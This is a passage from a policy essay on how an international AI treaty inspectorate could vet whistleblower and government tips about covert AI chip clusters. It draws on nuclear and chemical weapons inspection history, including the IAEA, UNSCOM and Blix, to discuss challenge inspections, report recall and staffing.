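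The IAEA normally asks the accused state first. Under the draft treaty, a government that receives a formal query has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Unlike uranium, chips leave no particles behind, and a company could move 250 eight-chip servers by lorry well within five days. The cables and cooling units left behind would prove little. AI inspectors therefore seem to have more reason than nuclear inspectors to visit a site before asking about it. This is an inference from the nuclear cases. A site with a large fixed power supply might be harder to empty.

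If the serial numbers are correct, the agency should request a challenge inspection and not approach the researchers until inspectors are at the gate. The draft lets officials watch the site during the 24 hours before entry and inspect vehicles that leave. If the engineer never replies, the agency could ask the data centre's operator where the missing chips are. The agency would ask this after any failed count, so the question would not expose the engineer. It could ask without mentioning the battery plant, then compare the operator's answer with what it already knows.

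### Review and recall

Because the agency has no handlers, nobody's career depends on the engineer, which removes the most obvious cause of handler bias. But staff who have spent weeks on a tip may still want the inspection to succeed. A small review team that did not work on the tip should read the whole file and be able to put its objections to the council. The team could also re-examine a random sample of rejected tips, much as the FBI now selects sources at random for validation. Otherwise the agency would rarely learn which tips it had wrongly rejected.

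If inspectors find an empty hall, and later learn that a dismissed employee at the data centre had copied the serial numbers from the company's files, the agency must withdraw the report and warn everyone who relied on it. That will be difficult if governments have already used the report in their own assessments. The agency could number each copy, record who received it, and attach the withdrawal to the report itself, as the DIA began to do after Iraq. Recall would matter even more than in 2003, because the draft lets states cite credible evidence as grounds for using force. The agency would still have to find the missing chips.

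### When a government sends the tip

Many tips would come from states. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to rely mainly on its members for key intelligence, because it would be unprecedented to give such a body a strong enough intelligence service of its own. Suppose Country C reports that "a reliable source with direct access" has seen chips at the battery plant. The agency cannot question that source, and Country C will probably refuse to name them.

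The agency can still ask Country C about its own checks. Has one of its officers met the person? Did that person see the chips or only hear about them? How many people did the report's information come from, and has Country C shared the report with allies who may send it in too? Country C can answer these questions without identifying anyone. If it refuses, the agency should treat the report only as a reason to look at its own records.

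Anonymity also makes it hard to tell whether the two reports come from the same person, because the engineer may have told Country C too. The agency can't ask Country C without revealing that it has an insider. It can compare the reports' details and wording, but it should not count them as independent unless one contains something the other's source could not have known.

The agency should also be careful about what it shares with member states. The revised draft commits it to giving everything to Washington and Beijing, which is almost the opposite of Blix's rule in Iraq that intelligence should flow only one way, to the inspectors. The two governments may not join otherwise, since Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on making their own assessments. But sharing everything would discourage insiders and other states from reporting to the agency.

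### Would insiders in closed states come forward?

The inspectorate most needs insiders when AI projects are hard to detect by measurement. Scher cites research which found that about half the algorithmic advances behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and he calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert projects.

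Scher and colleagues are hopeful that insiders would speak, because people in a secret project may themselves fear superintelligence. Their draft also provides asylum for whistleblowers and their families. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers some support for their optimism. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers studied had a moral motive, and at least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they reported. But 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats.

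Those figures are of little use for judging closed states. Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, 73 per cent of the cases were American, and all of the tips succeeded. Such a sample would leave out anyone the police arrested before the message got out. Insiders in closed states do sometimes talk, as they did in Iraq, Cuba and the Soviet Union, but many of the best known did so after they had escaped. A similar delay would be harmful here, because a training run may last weeks. Daley points out that a system which detects a run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning.

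A project is also more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance is under 10 per cent. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, so future projects may have fewer human witnesses.

Money might persuade some people to report violations. Beri and Baker recommend paying them 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting fine, as American financial regulators do. Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see this as paying their citizens to defect. Rewards also attract people who invent reports, so the agency should pay only after an inspection has confirmed the report, but offer help with escape earlier. Even with these incentives, inspectors should not be reassured by a lack of tips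 from a closed country.

### States or an institution

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, while treaties with more members used an institution in nearly half of cases. They favour a new organisation for AI because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and an institution's findings would be harder for other states to dismiss as political.

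Using the same data, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that institutions were responsible for nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections. They still recommend starting with bilateral oversight and preparing an international inspectorate for later. The data describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, so they can't show which kind of inspector judged allegations better. For example, the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspection counts as an arrangement, although no state has ever requested one.

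An international institution seems better suited to judging tips than a bilateral system, because it can combine reports from several countries with its own records and learn over time whose tips prove accurate. In a bilateral system, the country that makes an accusation also assesses it. Still, bilateral inspection may be all that is politically possible, given American opposition to anything global, and two rivals have a strong incentive to check each other carefully.

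Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that certain anomalies in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. This would suit the engineer's case well, because the agency might never need to mention a source if 2,000 missing chips triggered an inspection. Automatic triggers would not help with hardware that nobody had declared.

### Hiring former intelligence officers

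A former case officer would know to ask Country C whether anyone had met its source, and might recognise a planted story that an AI specialist would miss. UNSCOM's experience shows that such people are valuable but risky to use. Scott Ritter's unit made UNSCOM's tips usable, but the spying scandal discredited the whole organisation.

Refusing to hire such people would not remove the danger, because engineers can report to governments too. The agency may also struggle to hire its own engineers. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that cannot pay that much will be tempted to borrow experts from governments and companies, which is how UNSCOM became dependent on a few countries.

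Blix's arrangement in 2002 seems the best model, though it comes from a single organisation that worked in Iraq for less than four months. He put inspectors on the UN payroll and allowed only himself and one intelligence officer to receive tips. An AI inspectorate would get far more tips and would need several such officers, from different countries. They could question the states that supply tips and help to review doubtful cases. They should not handle reports about their own country, and should learn an insider's name only if they need it.
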